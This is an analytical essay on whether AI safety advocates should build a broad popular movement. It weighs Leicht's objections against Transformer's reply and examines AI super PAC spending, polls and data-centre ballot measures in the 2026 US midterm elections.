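Leicht makes the case against trying to build a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay that appeared shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leicht was troubled that a programme as respected as MATS had started to train people for movement-building.

Leicht argues that most people who want AI regulated are not thinking about losing control of it. To attract them, a movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. Those concerns are easier to explain than catastrophic risk and win more votes, so the movement would gradually shift to campaigning on them instead of its founders' original concern.

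Leicht thinks better discipline would not solve this, because popular campaigns need a fixed demand and safety researchers keep revising theirs as the technology changes. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different reasons behind one policy, and could not easily have moved them on to another. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, would now have an obsolete demand.

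Road safety campaigners can move on from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no such measure. Some apparent victories could even increase the risk, for example if a company stops releasing its best model but keeps using it internally.

A vague movement would also put less pressure on politicians to address catastrophic risk. If they hear only that people want AI regulated, they can pass something popular that does little about that risk and expect the same reward as for an effective law.

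Leicht also worries that the attempt could damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. By Leicht's account, they were persuaded partly because opposition on the populist right looked genuine, while PauseAI's contribution was comparatively minor. If safety funders had organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it artificial. A politician who hears from 5,000 protesters cares less about their votes than about the millions of people who might agree with them, and protesters recruited by a foundation are poor evidence of what everyone else thinks.

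Protesters can make moderates look reasonable, but Leicht notes that this works only if the public sees the two groups as separate. Expert groups and protest groups in AI safety often share funders, so an opponent could use the protesters' worst moment against both. Leicht prefers narrow organisations that represent a particular group, such as artists or workers, and considers Encode a good example.

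This is a strong argument against secretly funding a movement and pretending it arose by itself, but a weaker one against open campaigning. A union that pays organisers to recruit members still has real members, and a politician can learn something from how many people join. Leicht's preferred groups might also share funders with the expert organisations, in which case opponents could accuse them of the same thing.

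### The reply from people who want a broader base

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people outside the field) gives the main reply, which is that experts have already tried to get laws by talking privately to companies and officials, and have achieved too little. Congress will regulate AI in some way, and Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects the organised groups that take part to determine what the law contains. McCoy warns that the law will leave out the safety field's concerns if the field stays away from politics.

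McCoy does not think people have to care about extinction first. In McCoy's view, protests about jobs, surveillance and children would be about the "symptoms" of a problem that safety researchers also recognise: a few very powerful companies answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, likewise wants to use data centres and children's safety as "side roads" to the subject of catastrophic risk.

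Leicht and his critics agree that existential risk is a low priority for the public. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, it ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Leicht concludes that a popular movement will push existential risk aside, while Transformer concludes that it can get onto the agenda only as part of a wider coalition.

A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose experts acting alone have a one-in-ten chance of passing a law that does everything they want, while a coalition has an even chance of passing one that does a third as much. If the full law counts as 1, the expected benefit is 0.10 for the experts and about 0.17 for the coalition. If the allies' demands leave room for only a tenth of what the experts want, the coalition's figure falls to 0.05. So a safety group should join only if it can keep a reasonable share of its demands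 in the final bill. Transformer offers no evidence of how often that happens.

The article is more convincing about the field's insularity. In an earlier survey of 17 prominent people in AI safety, the most common complaints were that the field's arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell sincere efforts to reduce risk from an attempt to gain power, because both involve raising money and making private deals. The article also cites a report in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women work in the field. If the field leaves out many of the people most worried about AI, its members will probably struggle to explain their work to them.

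Some readers objected that this criticism was out of date. In the discussion of an earlier Transformer article about insularity, one pointed out that training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and that BlueDot Impact advertises on LinkedIn. But a reader of the later article wrote that people who join safety organisations without sharing the "doom thinking" are made to feel crazy. Another warned that if campaigners present AI safety as one more left-wing cause, they will lose the populist right, whose help they needed in 2025.

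Two events show how a public campaign can embarrass the experts. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

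Leicht had predicted this sort of association. Transformer draws the opposite lesson, that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism did not produce the violence people might have feared. Nobody can settle this from one attack. The suspect's posts on an open server do not show that PauseAI influenced him, and nobody can know whether a larger, better-organised movement would have stopped him.

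### What the midterm elections showed

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first real test of AI money in a general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Gage, using a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from committees that favour light regulation.

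The largest of those industry networks, Leading the Future, had backing from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. Public First won several of its races. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had eleven targets, all of whom lost.

The record of eleven out of eleven is less impressive than it sounds, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven targets were only ten people, and nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave against Republicans. The wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is little evidence that the money made the difference.

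Sorting the candidates Gage names by party as well as by backer shows how little the AI money may have mattered.

| Backer | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future, leaving out safe seats | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever side paid for their advertisements. In Florida's 25th district, a Republican backed by safety money lost to a Democrat backed by industry money. The sample is small and the committees did not choose races at random, but a candidate's party predicts the results much better than AI policy does.

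A primary avoids this problem, because both candidates belong to the same party. In June, Public First spent about $15 million in a New York Democratic primary to support Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Public First's spending might have gained the cause little even if Bores had won. One of Transformer's readers argued that heavy spending in contested primaries also puts off potential allies, who dislike seeing outside groups try to buy a seat.

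Opinion polls support this. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a national poll that let voters name their most important issue in their own words. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, which put the subject joint 19th. However, Gage reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Together, the polls show that many voters were concerned about AI and data centres, but hardly any voted mainly for that reason.

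The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. This modest verdict is more credible coming from Transformer, which might be expected to exaggerate the success of safety groups because its publisher, Tarbell, is a Coefficient grantee. Chow (2026) gave AI more credit, arguing in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. This may be true of close contests, where a small group of committed voters can change the result.

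AI moved voters most clearly on the issue of data centres. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, 40 went against the industry. Candidates noticed this opposition. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, most often about the cost of living or corruption. Tech Oversight campaigns on these issues and wanted Democrats to win, so it had a reason to count generously. At least one advertisement, in Montana, featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

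Leicht was therefore right about what moves the public. WilmerHale lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but not catastrophic risk, as the AI issues on which candidates campaigned. But the elections did not test his prediction that founders lose control of their movement, because safety organisations did not found the opposition to data centres. Residents, unions and Democratic campaigners had their own reasons to oppose data centres and would have done so without safety organisations.

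The critics can also claim some support. Hashim thinks a law with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models could pass in early 2027, though it would still need the president's signature. He thinks so partly because he expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. That could help the safety cause even if the money changed no votes, as long as politicians believe it did. But the Democrats' landslide did far more than any coalition on AI to make such a law likely, so the law's prospects are poor evidence that broad campaigning works.

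Whoever created the opportunity, it favours people who have bills ready. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised anyone who wanted AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the midterms and finish before the next primaries. That is work for policy experts, including former Horizon fellows.

### Allies who share a demand but not a reason

An alliance against new data centres can end when one side gets what it wants. Someone who worries about catastrophic risk may support a ban because less computing power would slow the race to build more capable models. A resident near a proposed site may support it to keep electricity bills down. If the developer offers to pay for a new power station, the resident no longer has a reason to campaign, and the safety campaigner loses an ally without having slowed the race.

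Such offers are likely. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect that business-friendly Democrats would rather have agreements that compensate local communities than outright bans. Other Democrats want to begin with widely popular measures, such as limits on addictive features aimed at children. A separate group supports the safety lobby's demands, including independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on chip exports. A party insider told them that the party had "no plan" and that its tribes were fighting in the dark.

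The different reasons would matter less if meeting the shared demand reduced the risk by itself. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centres. A delay on that scale could slow frontier AI, whatever the voters' reasons for wanting it. But companies could instead put the same computers in another state or country, which would satisfy the neighbours and leave the risk almost unchanged.

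Allies can drift in this way without anyone misleading them. CFAR followed its leaders and donors, but a political coalition is likely to move towards what most of its members want. In AI politics, most of them want lower bills, secure jobs and safer chatbots. These are worthwhile aims, but a safety group that counts every such victory as its own has replaced the goal of reducing catastrophic risk with the goal of winning.

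A group can guard against this by deciding before negotiations start which compromises it would refuse. It might support a ban on data centres while stating publicly that it will not endorse a federal bill without independent testing of the most capable models. Its allies would then know its position, and its donors could see if it later changed. Public First could hold the people it helped to elect to the same standard by publishing how each of them votes when party leaders offer a popular child-safety bill that omits independent testing.
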